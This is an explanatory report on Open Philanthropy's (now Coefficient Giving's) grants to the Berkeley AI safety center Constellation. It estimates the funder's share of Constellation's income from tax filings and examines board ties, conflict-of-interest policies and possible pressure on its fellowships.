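# Open Philanthropy's Funding of Constellation and Its Visiting Fellowship

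## Constellation, its fellowships and the published grants

Constellation is a nonprofit research center in Berkeley, California, that hosts people working on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It gives researchers from many organizations a shared office, meals and events, and runs fellowships that bring others there for a few months. Its Visiting Fellowship is for people already working full-time in the field. Constellation's largest published grants come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The published grants, from June 2023 to June 2024, total $22.95 million.

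A nonprofit that gets most of its money from one funder may find it hard to disagree with that funder, and may come to share its priorities without being asked to. But foundations ordinarily fund organizations whose goals they already share, and many nonprofits do well under such an arrangement. Deciding which of these descriptions fits Constellation better requires knowing where it came from, what its fellowships provide and what the grants were for.

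Constellation says its purpose is to make sure that people develop, deploy and govern "transformative AI" safely. The term refers to AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of an industrial revolution. Constellation is concerned about a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, events that kill enormous numbers of people, and authoritarian regimes that AI makes impossible to dislodge. Its staff find and place people in AI safety jobs, help founders start organizations, help existing organizations grow, and convene people from across the field. They also support fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run for outside researchers. The Visiting Fellowship is therefore a small part of Constellation's work, which matters when interpreting grants to Constellation as a whole.

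### From Redwood's office to a separate nonprofit

Constellation began when Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that started in 2021, needed an office for its own staff and invited others to share it. In an early recruiting post, Redwood described Constellation as a shared office for "longtermist" organizations, those that give great weight to humanity's long-run future. People from the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy often worked there.

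The office soon became a large part of what Redwood did. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* reproduces parts of Redwood's 2022 Form 990, the annual public tax return for US nonprofits. Redwood listed Constellation first among its programs, ahead of its AI research, and had a full-time head of Constellation operations among its officers. At that point, the program hosted a handful of organizations and individuals and put on talks, meals and community events for them.

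In 2023 Redwood spun the program off into a new nonprofit, Constellation Research Center. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, a profile based on tax filings, lists a transfer of $4,341,360 from Redwood to the nonprofit. The description of the transfer refers to a grant that Redwood had received for use only on Constellation, along with other assets belonging to the program. Cause IQ also classes the nonprofit as a subordinate organization of Redwood, which seems to conflict with Constellation's description of its parent body as an independent nonprofit.

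Constellation and Redwood kept some ties after the separation. Nate Thomas, who cofounded Redwood and led it for two years, became chief executive of Constellation. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* lists him in that role and as Redwood's board chair. He no longer runs Constellation. In December 2026 its interim chief executive was Nicole Ross, who had led its convening team.

The legal name has also changed, which can make the filings confusing. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, another nonprofit profile, uses both "Constellation Institute Inc" and "Constellation Research Center Inc" for one organization, with tax number 93-2465256, and dates its tax-exempt ruling to January 2024. The same number appears on *Constellation Institute, Inc*, a donation page under the current name. The institute is now the legal entity, and the research center is its main project.

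### Open Philanthropy and the source of its money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and Asana. It became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff choose and investigate grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. For this reason, Open Philanthropy writes on its grant pages that it "recommended" a grant, and Good Ventures lists many of the same grants in its own database.

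The new name came with a push to bring in other donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the name in a press release on November 18, 2025, and said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014. Good Ventures remained the main source of funds, but other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement.

Coefficient Giving is also by far the largest funder of AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field's donors, counts about $400 million in public AI safety grants from it in 2025. The next largest funder was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, with about $60 million. It was therefore close to normal for an AI safety nonprofit that needed several million dollars a year to have Open Philanthropy as its main funder.

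### What the two fellowships provide

Constellation launched its two main fellowships in late 2023, announcing them together as the Astra Fellowship and the Visiting Researcher Program. It offered housing and travel to participants in both, but a stipend only to Astra fellows. The second program was later called "Visiting Fellows", as in Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* for the fall 2025 cohort, and is now the Visiting Fellowship.

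The fellowship's terms have changed little. According to Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, fellows in 2026 come to Berkeley for three to six months, with a new cohort each quarter. Constellation pays for their housing and for travel to and from the program. Fellows can use the office at any hour and get lunch and dinner there every weekday. They set their own schedules and have no mandatory activities, but Constellation expects them to be in the office at least three days a week on average. They cannot take part remotely and may spend at most six months in the program in any two-year period.

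Fellows receive no stipend. Applicants must already work full-time on AI safety at a nonprofit, a university, an AI company, a think tank or a government, and they continue that work during the fellowship. In most cases, an employer or another grant presumably keeps paying the fellow's salary while Constellation covers the cost of being in Berkeley. Constellation says it may arrange a paid residency or help find funding for applicants who cannot afford to attend without a stipend.

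Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* costs much more per person. It offers a stipend of $8,400 a month for five months, or $42,000 in all. Fellows who run experiments on machine learning systems also get about $15,000 a month for computing power, or about $75,000 over the five months. The stipend and computing budget for one such fellow come to about $117,000, before the cost of office space or staff. Each fellow has a mentor, and Constellation's staff help manage the research.

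The two programs also serve people at different career stages. Astra is largely for people who want to move into AI safety and does not require experience in the field. Constellation reports that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Visiting fellows already work in the field and come for contacts and collaborators. Dividing a grant for "fellowships" by headcount would therefore be a mistake, because Astra would almost certainly use most of the money even if both programs had the same number of people.

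### The grants to Constellation

Open Philanthropy has published three entries for grants to Constellation. The last of them covers two grants.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Program area |
|---|---:|---|---|
| June 2023 | $3,000,000 | Office space in Berkeley | Global catastrophic risks |
| April 2024 | $3,200,000 | General support | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| June 2024 | $16,750,000 | Programs and related operating expenses | Global catastrophic risks capacity building |
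| **Total** | **$22,950,000** | | |

The 2023 grant paid for the office while Constellation was still part of Redwood. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* describes a workspace used by people from roughly 20 organizations, including some Open Philanthropy staff, who were trying to improve humanity's long-run future. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Coworking Space* has the same amount and description but is dated May 2023. The two databases may record different steps in making the grant, but they clearly describe one payment, so adding them together would double-count it.

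Open Philanthropy's grants list also shows a separate $5,300,000 general support grant to Redwood that year, alongside the office grant. That money does not belong in Constellation's total, even though one organization was still running both Redwood and Constellation.

By April 2024 Constellation was a nonprofit in its own right, and Open Philanthropy described it as "an independent research center" when it recommended $3.2 million for general support. Constellation could spend the money on any of its work, including visiting fellows' housing, rent or salaries, and the grant description doesn't show how it was used. The grant came from the program area for risks from advanced AI, whereas the earlier office grant fell under global catastrophic risks in general, which also includes pandemics.

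The two grants of June 2024, which total $16.75 million, make up 73% of the total. Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* gives their date but, like the funder's own entry, lists only their combined sum. Neither the split between the grants nor the number of years they were meant to cover is public. The missing duration matters more for estimating how much Constellation receives annually. Over one year, the grants would be several times larger than anything Open Philanthropy had given Constellation before. Over three years, they would come to about $5.6 million a year, a much smaller increase.

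These grants came from a third program area, capacity building, which is Open Philanthropy's name for grants that increase the number and skill of people working on global catastrophic risks. They were for Constellation's activities and related operating expenses. As examples, Open Philanthropy lists research, accelerating research, workshops on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and field-building activities "such as residencies and fellowship programs".

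That last phrase comes closest to describing the Visiting Fellowship, which none of the grants mentions by name. The program had been running for some months by June 2024, so it is reasonable to think that "fellowship programs" includes it, but the phrase fits Astra equally well. "Residencies" is less clear. It might mean the paid residencies that Constellation sometimes arranges for visiting researchers, or longer stays by people who were not fellows. It cannot mean the Generator Residency, a three-month program for AI safety generalists, because Constellation opened that only in 2026.

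The program's share of the $22.95 million therefore cannot be worked out from the grant descriptions. Even with a precise budget, the fellowship's cost would be debatable, because much of what a visiting fellow receives is a place in an office that Constellation would run anyway. The fellowship would look much more expensive if the count included a share of the rent, the kitchen and the events staff than if it covered only housing and travel, and neither method is obviously wrong.

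### Support through other organizations

One Open Philanthropy grant names a Constellation fellowship, but it is Astra rather than the Visiting Fellowship. In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $617,000 to AI Safety Support, an organization separate from Constellation, to support individuals taking part in Astra. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* describes the program as pairing independent researchers with experienced advisors for a project of two to three months. Astra was shorter then than it is now. Open Philanthropy updated the grant amount in July 2024, so older lists of its grants may have a different figure.

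Adding this grant would bring the total to $23.57 million. It is better counted separately because Constellation did not receive it, and Constellation's accounts should not show it as a grant from Open Philanthropy. But it lowered the cost of running Astra, and a count of grants to Constellation alone would leave it out.

Redwood's early grants are a larger omission. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in each of 2021 and 2022, when Constellation was not yet a separate organization. Anonymous critics of Redwood estimated in 2023 that it had received just over $21 million from all sources, and that about $7 million of this had gone to running Constellation, with the rest for Redwood's own operations.

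The estimate is rough, but Redwood's tax return makes it plausible. A third of a $10 million grant is about $3.3 million a year. According to Intellispect, Redwood spent $2.07 million on occupancy and $1.19 million on office expenses in 2022, a total of almost the same amount. Some of that was for Redwood's own researchers, who also worked in the building, but Constellation's meals, events and staff would have added costs under other headings. If a third of Open Philanthropy's $20 million did go to Constellation, Open Philanthropy's support for it up to mid-2024 was closer to $30 million than $23 million. None of the additional money was for the Visiting Fellowship, which did not yet exist.

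Other donors to Redwood may also have helped pay for the office. Future of Life Institute's *Redwood Research Group, Inc* (2023) records a $500,000 general support grant to Redwood and mentions Constellation among Redwood's activities. Redwood could have spent all, some or none of the grant on the office.

### Grants since June 2024

Web searches turn up no published grant from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving to Constellation dated 2025 or 2026. These searches are not a substitute for a full check of the funder's databases, and a grant might be missing even from those for ordinary reasons. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it publishes "the vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. It sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first, and in rare cases it withholds a grant when publishing it could put the recipient's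 safety, privacy or work at risk. An earlier version of the policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, also mentions delays from a backlog of unwritten pages.

A grant made in the second half of 2026 could easily be unpublished for one of these reasons. A grant from early 2025 is less likely to be, unless the funder chose to keep it private, and nobody outside knows how much money is granted privately. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* bases its $400 million figure for 2025 on public grants and has no total for the rest. It is also possible that there was no new grant because the June 2024 money was meant to last several years. Constellation kept both fellowships going in the meantime. It took applications for a fall 2026 cohort of visiting fellows and scheduled an Astra round for September 2026 to February 2027.

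## How much of Constellation's budget comes from one funder

Constellation's public tax returns don't name its donors, so the share of its income that comes from Open Philanthropy can only be estimated. It was probably about 80% in 2023 and probably between 70% and 92% in 2024, though the 2024 figures are less complete.

### What the public can see in a tax return

According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, nonprofits with at least $200,000 in revenue or at least $500,000 in assets must file a full Form 990. The full return covers income, spending, assets and officers' pay. It also separates contributions from program service revenue, which is what a nonprofit earns by charging for its services. For Constellation, this would include fees from organizations that use its office.

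A public charity such as Constellation must name its large donors to the tax authority on an attachment called Schedule B, but it can remove the names from the copy it releases. Readers can therefore see how much Constellation received in contributions, but not who gave the money.

Donors' own tax returns fill part of this gap. Charities that make grants list each recipient on the IRS's *Schedule I (Form 990)* (2023), which has separate columns for cash, other assets and the purpose of the grant. Private foundations list their grants on Form 990-PF. Constellation's first money came through Redwood, a charity, which had received much of it from Good Ventures, a private foundation, so both had to report what they gave.

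### Where the 2023 money came from

Constellation had revenue of $5,958,891 in 2023, according to Cause IQ. Contributions made up $4,895,655 of this (82%) and program service revenue $1,062,306 (18%). Constellation spent $2,812,000 and ended the year with assets of $4,480,818.

All of the contributions seem to have come through Redwood. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a profile based on tax filings, lists two grants from Redwood in 2023 totaling $5,095,655, the smaller about $200,000. If the smaller grant was exactly $200,000, the larger was $4,895,655, which matches Constellation's contributions to the dollar. Cause IQ's profile lists a lower figure for the transfer from Redwood, $4,341,360, but this may be only the cash part. The other $554,295 could be furniture, equipment or other property.

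The restricted grant that Redwood passed on is almost certainly Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant for the office. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 lists a payment of exactly that amount to Redwood for running a coworking space. This grant alone equals 50% of Constellation's 2023 revenue.

The true share could be below 50% if Redwood had already spent some of the grant before the separation. It is more likely to be well above 50%, because most of Redwood's other money also came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $20 million in 2021 and 2022, about 95% of critics' estimate of Redwood's total funding, and the $5.3 million grant of 2023 was in addition to that. If 95% of the $1.9 million that Redwood passed on beyond the office grant also came from Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy's share of Constellation's revenue would be 81%.

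| What counts as Open Philanthropy's money | Amount | Share of 2023 revenue |
|---|---:|---:|
| The office grant only | $3.00 million | 50% |
| The $4,341,360 transfer | $4.34 million | 73% |
| The office grant and 95% of other contributions | $4.80 million | 81% |
| All contributions | $4.90 million | 82% |
| All contributions and all fees | $5.96 million | 100% |

The last row is an extreme case, but Open Philanthropy may have paid some of the fees, since some of its staff worked at Constellation. Some other members also relied on Open Philanthropy for money. Good Ventures Foundation paid one of them, the Alignment Research Center, $1.25 million in the year to June 2023. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding AI safety, Constellation could have lost some of its fees along with its grants.

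### Why 2023 was an unusual year

Constellation's revenue in 2023 was mostly a one-time transfer, and much of it was still unspent at the end of the year. Office fees were 18% of revenue, but this understates their importance because they equaled 38% of spending. By that measure, Constellation needed donations for about 62% of its costs.

The return also seems to cover only a few months of operations. Nate Thomas, then chief executive, earned $91,091 from Constellation in 2023 and $274,975 in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Constellation Research Center Inc*. Another officer, James Bregan, earned $103,953 in 2023 and $249,664 in 2024. If their salaries were about the same in both years, Constellation paid them for only four or five months of 2023. At the same rate, spending for a full year would be about $7 million to $8 million, and fees would be about $2.5 million to $3 million. These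 figures are rough because a new organization has some one-time costs and may not hire its officers on the day it opens.

They also cover little of the Visiting Fellowship, which began only in late 2023. In that year's return, Constellation still described educational programs and training as future plans, so nearly all the spending must have been on the office and its staff.

The fellowship probably depends more on donations than Constellation as a whole does. Organizations can pay for their employees' desks, but Constellation covers visiting fellows' housing, travel and meals, so the program earns little or no income. If almost all of Constellation's donations come from one funder, almost all of the fellowship's money does too. The 18% of revenue that came from fees could help fund it only if the office made a surplus, and there is no sign that it did.

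### Why the 2024 grants exceed the year's income

Open Philanthropy's published grants to Constellation in 2024 total $19.95 million. Lucido Data gives Constellation's revenue that year as $12.6 million, which would mean that Open Philanthropy supplied 158% of Constellation's income, an impossible share. Holdings gives revenue of $13.1 million, perhaps because it measures income before certain deductions, but the share would still be 152%.

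The calculation fails because a grant announced in one year is often counted as income in a later one. Foundations commonly pay large grants in installments. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation recorded $369.4 million in new grants and paid out $320.9 million in cash. At year's end it still owed grantees $188.2 million.

However, installments alone do not explain the gap. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit normally counts an unconditional promise of money as income when it receives the promise, even if the payments are spread over three years. If all the 2024 grants had been unconditional promises made that year, Constellation's revenue should have been about $20 million or more.

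A recipient counts a conditional grant as income only as it meets the conditions, such as running a program or reaching a fundraising target. If it doesn't meet them, the funder can keep the money or take it back. Some of the June 2024 money may have been conditional. The parties may also have signed part of the agreement after the end of the year, or Constellation may count grants only when the cash arrives.

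At least $7.35 million of the grants fell outside Constellation's 2024 revenue, and more did if Constellation had other income that year. That money can't have been in the 2023 accounts, since Redwood's transfer appears to explain all of that year's contributions. It was presumably recorded as income in 2025 or later, which fits with the lack of a newly published grant.

The balance sheet also suggests that Constellation received some money that it could not yet count as income. Its assets grew from $4.5 million to $18.3 million in 2024, and this $13.8 million increase was more than its entire revenue. Lucido Data lists its expenses as $0, but the real figure must be missing, because two officers alone earned more than $500,000. Even if Constellation spent no more than in 2023, its debts and other obligations must have grown by about $4 million, unless it had large investment gains. Grant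 money received in advance would count as an obligation, but so would future rent, because accounting rules treat a long lease as both an asset and a debt.

Open Philanthropy's share of Constellation's 2024 revenue depends on how much of the June grant money Constellation counted that year. If it counted half, as it might for a grant covering two years, that amount plus the $3.2 million general support grant comes to $11.6 million, or 92% of revenue. If it counted a third, the total is $8.8 million, or 70%.

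The 92% estimate leaves about $1 million for all other income, close to what Constellation earned in fees in 2023. But fees for a full year should have been higher, which favors a lower estimate. About 80% would be a reasonable guess if fees were between $2.5 million and $3 million and nearly all donations came from Open Philanthropy.

The full 2024 return would narrow the range because it splits revenue between contributions and fees, which neither profile does. The 2025 return would be even more useful because it should show how much of the June 2024 money arrived later, but it may not be public for some time. The IRS received Constellation's 2023 return in mid-November 2024, and on the same schedule it would receive the 2025 return in November 2026.

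### Donations and company fellowships

Constellation also accepts gifts from individuals through its donation page, but if Redwood's grant made up all of its contributions in 2023, nobody else gave it anything that year. According to Cause IQ, California listed Constellation's charity registration as delinquent in February 2025, which meant it was not allowed to ask for donations in the state. Charities often get this status because of late paperwork, and it may have ended long ago.

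The Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship, which Constellation's staff support, could be a larger source of income. Constellation Institute doesn't mention on its staff page whether the companies pay for this work. It would be normal for them to pay, since managing research and hosting fellows takes staff time and desks. But Constellation might pay for some of it itself, because training AI safety researchers is part of its purpose.

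Any payments from the companies would probably count as program service revenue if they bought a service, or as contributions if they made a donation. The payments can't have affected the 2023 estimate, because both programs started later. By 2026 they could have lowered Coefficient Giving's share of the budget considerably, which would make Constellation more reliant on the companies whose technology its researchers study.

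### Who could replace Coefficient Giving

A grantee that gets 80% of its money from one funder is much safer if others could replace that funder. Constellation would probably need at least $10 million a year. It had 13 employees in 2023 and now lists more than 30 staff, so it must cost more to run than the $7 million to $8 million a year suggested by its first return. One five-month round of Astra would add about $2.3 million for twenty fellows with stipends and full computing budgets.

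In 2025, few other AI safety funders could have made a grant of that size. Rough estimates for the largest of them suggest this changed in 2026.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | $10 million as a share of 2026 giving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 1% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 3% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 4% |
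| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 10% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 33% |

Some of the 2026 figures are little more than extrapolations. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the Longview estimate assumes the second half of 2026 will be like the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all causes. The $250 million is for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models.

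Longview could now replace Coefficient Giving's support without using much of its budget, if its donors wanted to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, would have more difficulty doing so. It made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports individuals and new projects, makes grants of only $5,000 to $200,000. Constellation would need dozens of grants like these to cover one year.

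Much of the expected growth comes from the rising value of AI companies. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The $40 billion included giving to every cause, so AI safety would receive only part of it.

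Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At that valuation, 5% of the company is worth about $75 billion. Shareholders usually can't sell for some months after a listing, so little of this money has probably reached nonprofits yet.

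Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. New donors whose wealth depends on AI companies would reduce Constellation's risk from losing one funder, but if AI share prices fell sharply, several of its possible replacements for Coefficient Giving could have less to give at the same time. Good Ventures, by comparison, had assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. Open Philanthropy's published grants to Constellation total about 0.3% of that, so the foundation could easily afford to continue its support.

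## Whether the funder's ties limit Constellation's independence

Constellation calls itself independent, and legally it is. It has its own charity status and board, which chooses the chief executive and approves the budget. A funder can attach conditions to its grants, but it can't overrule the board on anything else.

Financial independence means being able to survive the loss of any one funder. Constellation would have struggled to do so in 2023, when Open Philanthropy supplied an estimated 80% of its income. Intellectual independence means that the people who run and use the research center feel free to disagree with the funder, even when it might cost them money. This is harder to measure than legal or financial independence, because people who keep an opinion to themselves leave no record of it.

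An organization can be financially independent of a funder even when their leaders have close ties. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. But according to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures pay no more than 20% of its operating expenses, so it could lose their support without closing. Open Philanthropy's share of Constellation's income has been about four times as high.

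Critics of close ties between funders and grantees think that grantmakers can't judge their friends objectively. Defenders think that in a small field, the people who understand the work best will inevitably know each other, and that a funder that avoided such ties would make worse grants.

### Friendships and the funder's judgment

Omega, the anonymous group that estimated Redwood's funding in 2023, described Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy. Two of Redwood's leaders had or used to have relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and a Redwood board member was married to another grantmaker there. One of Open Philanthropy's co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the space its own staff used at Constellation. Omega argued that these ties might prevent Open Philanthropy from evaluating Redwood fairly and partly explain why such a young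 organization received so much money.

Open Philanthropy had already defended working with friends in an essay on what it calls "hits-based" giving. Under this approach, a grant with a 90% chance of failure can still be worth making, because a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a funder does. The worst mistake is then to miss one of those successes. Open Philanthropy's program officers are often friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive grants, so excluding friends could mean losing some of the best ideas.

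For this reason, Open Philanthropy doesn't put "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest. Instead, its staff disclose relationships to whoever approves the grant, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues without the same ties. The argument is more convincing for finding grantees than for deciding how much to give them. A friend's enthusiasm may be a good reason to look at a new organization, but someone who doesn't know the founders could still decide whether it should get $2 million or $10 million.

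Omega thought that Redwood had received too much funding. Redwood received about 3.5 times as much per year as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at UC Berkeley, but in Omega's view did not produce 3.5 times as much. That ratio seems to include the third of Redwood's money that went to Constellation. Without that third, the ratio is about 2.3. Pay could explain much of the remaining difference, since a Redwood research engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 and an academic researcher $40,000 to $50,000. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of favoritism.

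The critics also argued that Redwood had little need to publish its research to impress Open Philanthropy, whose staff already knew Redwood's plans through its board and a shared office. Funders without those contacts had less information about Redwood's work. If the same is true of Constellation, its closeness to Open Philanthropy could make it harder to attract funders who might replace Open Philanthropy.

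### Funders on grantees' boards

One commenter replied to Omega that it is normal and responsible for funders to sit on the boards of organizations they support. The commenter cited FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose investors were criticized for not having board seats. The comparison isn't close, because investors have an ownership stake to protect and a charity's grantmaker does not.

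Some foundations put staff on grantees' boards. The Gates Foundation's 2010 *Board Service Policy and Guidelines* allowed employees to join a grantee's board in a few situations, such as when the foundation supplied more than half of the grantee's funding in a year. Constellation would probably have met that test in 2023 and 2024.

How grantees feel about having a funder on their board seems to depend on whether they have tried it. In Simply Secure's *Portfolio Support*, a study of organizations supported by a funder called GCE, over a third of survey respondents considered GCE's board seats not at all helpful. Some were afraid to discuss internal problems in front of a funder. But respondents with a GCE employee on their board viewed the practice more positively, and leaders with a GCE director or observer felt more comfortable asking for help. They may have trusted GCE more to begin with,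 which one grantee gave as its reason for accepting a GCE employee on its board. Simply Secure also described the practice as unique among nonprofit funders, but the Gates Foundation's policy contradicts this.

### Pressure to agree

About ten people, five of them Constellation members, told Omega that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others at Constellation. When asked to explain, Omega said people felt they had to act the way they thought funders and senior leaders wanted, for example in conversations at lunch.

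A commenter objected that this was too vague to judge, since every organization expects its members to behave in certain ways. Omega conceded that it was hard to judge. A researcher at ARC Evals, a group that had used Constellation's office while getting started, wrote that she had never felt she had to defer there. She also warned that she was socially close to Redwood, was happy to hold her ground and sometimes didn't notice things that bothered other people.

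Omega thought the pressure to defer was greater at Constellation than at Open Philanthropy's own offices. Dependence on grants could explain the difference. At Constellation, people who needed grants ate lunch with people who recommended them, while most people in Open Philanthropy's offices were presumably its employees, who don't apply to it for grants. Junior researchers may also have been deferring to well-known senior ones, and would have done so whoever paid for the office.

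This evidence is hard to check because the people who complained were anonymous, and it is several years old, from when Redwood still ran the office. A moderator advised readers of the discussion to wait for corroboration before relying on anonymous content. Nate Thomas, who led Redwood at the time, wrote that he shared many of the critics' concerns, but another commenter noted that his reply did not address conflicts of interest with funders.

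Omega promised a separate post on Constellation and Open Philanthropy. It then published a critique of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and said Anthropic would be next. The post on Constellation doesn't seem to have appeared.

### Which ties remain

After the separation from Redwood, Constellation's board probably included someone from Open Philanthropy. Lucido Data lists an Eli Rose, with no pay, in the filings for 2023 and 2024, which almost certainly means he was a director. A grantmaker of the same name joined Open Philanthropy in 2020. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Eli Rose*, he led the capacity building team and oversaw its grantmaking. No public source confirms that they are the same person, but in such a small field it would be a surprising coincidence if they weren't.

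If they are, one of Constellation's directors worked for its main funder when that funder made its largest grants. The June 2024 grants came from Rose's area, but this doesn't show that he chose or approved them. It isn't clear when he became head of the team, Open Philanthropy's entries for the grants don't name an investigator, and he may have stayed out of the decision.

The arrangement would not have been unusual for Open Philanthropy. Redwood's board, for example, included the person who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for technical AI safety research, according to Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra*.

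By mid-2026, Rose had left the funder, Coefficient Giving, and was starting an AI strategy research organization. His cofounder was a resident at Constellation, according to *Benjamin Chang*, a profile from the research training program MATS. Whether Rose is still on Constellation's board isn't public. Constellation Institute's website lists its staff but not its directors.

Nicole Ross, the interim chief executive, previously worked at Coefficient Giving, GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that Rose has said his team funded. Her past employment is a weaker tie than a current employee of the funder sitting on the board, because Ross has no say over Coefficient Giving's grants and no duty to it. Her experience at the funder could help Constellation apply for grants, and she may also share some of the funder's assumptions.

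It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving's staff still work in the office. Open Philanthropy mentioned them in its entry for the 2023 office grant but not in its 2024 entries. On a 2026 recruitment page, a Constellation employee says that staff there can work with leading organizations in grantmaking, research and policy. That suggests funders are still in contact with Constellation, but not necessarily that they work in its office. The presence of the funder's staff in the office may matter more to visiting fellows than who is on the board, since fellows meet people at meals and events.

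Friendly grantmakers may also offer Constellation less protection than they appear to. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs another shared workspace in Berkeley, believes that Open Philanthropy has been stifled by concern for the public image of its main funder, Good Ventures. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast in which he discusses this view. If he is right, Good Ventures could stop paying for some kinds of work even if the grantmakers still supported it.

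### What conflict-of-interest rules can prevent

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list family members, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests might overlap with their work, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict. It may ask the investigator to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer, or require recusal, which means the investigator takes no part in the grant. Its recommendation depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, so recusal is less likely in a field that few people understand well.

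Coefficient Giving also discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests they become observers or give detailed feedback instead. This guidance may be fairly new. The public summary Open Philanthropy had online in August 2025 contained no section on board service, though the full internal policy may have covered it.

The Gates Foundation had stricter rules in 2010. An employee who managed a grant could not serve on the grantee's board without the chief executive's approval, which was generally available only when the foundation was creating a new organization. Employees on a board had to leave discussions of the foundation's grants and could never make up a majority of the board. If Rose managed any of the grants to Constellation while on its board, he would have needed the chief executive's approval under these rules.

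Recusal can keep someone with an obvious conflict from deciding on a grant, but that person's colleagues will still know whose organization they are reviewing. On the grantee's side, a director with ties to the funder who leaves the room when the board discusses the funder's grants still helps choose the chief executive and set the strategy. The Gates Foundation gives the example of a board choosing between two strategies, one better for the grantee's long-term health and the other closer to the foundation's plans. The director has a conflict in that choice even though the board isn't discussing a grant.

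Directors also have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the charity's interests before their employer's. They generally can't tell their employer what they learn in confidence, even if the employer is about to give the charity millions of dollars. A funder's employee on the board may therefore know about a serious problem at the charity and be unable to tell the funder.

Recusal works less well on a small board. Lucido Data's profile lists only Tyler Storlie and Rose as unpaid in 2024. If they and Thomas, then chief executive, were the only directors, Storlie would have been the only other director able to question Thomas whenever Rose was recused. The board may have been larger, since such profiles can leave people out.

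Rules about who approves grants also do little to stop people from deferring to a funder. A researcher who avoids criticizing Coefficient Giving at lunch is probably thinking about future grants and can't know who will review them.

Outsiders can't easily check how well the funder's rules work. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017 and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect people's privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. GiveWell still names some of the people involved. According to its *Relationship Disclosures*, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a GiveWell board member, recuses herself from the board's decisions about two charities whose leaders help select some of Anthropic's directors. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a romantic relationship, but a poor reason not to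 publish a board seat, which the grantee must report on its tax return anyway.

Constellation doesn't seem to have published a conflict-of-interest policy of its own. Its full Form 990 should show whether it has one, who its directors are and how many of them count as independent. But the IRS judges a director's independence mainly by whether the charity pays the director or does business with the director's family, so an unpaid director who worked for the charity's largest funder would normally count as independent.

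## Whether the funding shapes what and whom the fellowships support

A funder can affect what a grantee does even without a seat on its board. It can attach written conditions that restrict a grant to certain activities. It can select grantees that already agree with it, so their priorities match without anyone changing their mind. The grantee may also drop ideas it expects the funder to dislike.

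Written conditions would appear in the grant agreement and in any later requests to spend the money differently. Selection would be the more likely explanation if Constellation had the same priorities before it received any money, or if the funder had rejected similar organizations with other priorities. Anticipation is the hardest to detect because an abandoned idea leaves little evidence. Former staff could describe proposals they dropped, or outsiders could check whether programs changed soon after the funder's preferences did.

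Constellation's grant agreements aren't public, and there is almost no period before Open Philanthropy's involvement to compare with, because Open Philanthropy was funding Redwood and its own staff were working in the office almost from the beginning.

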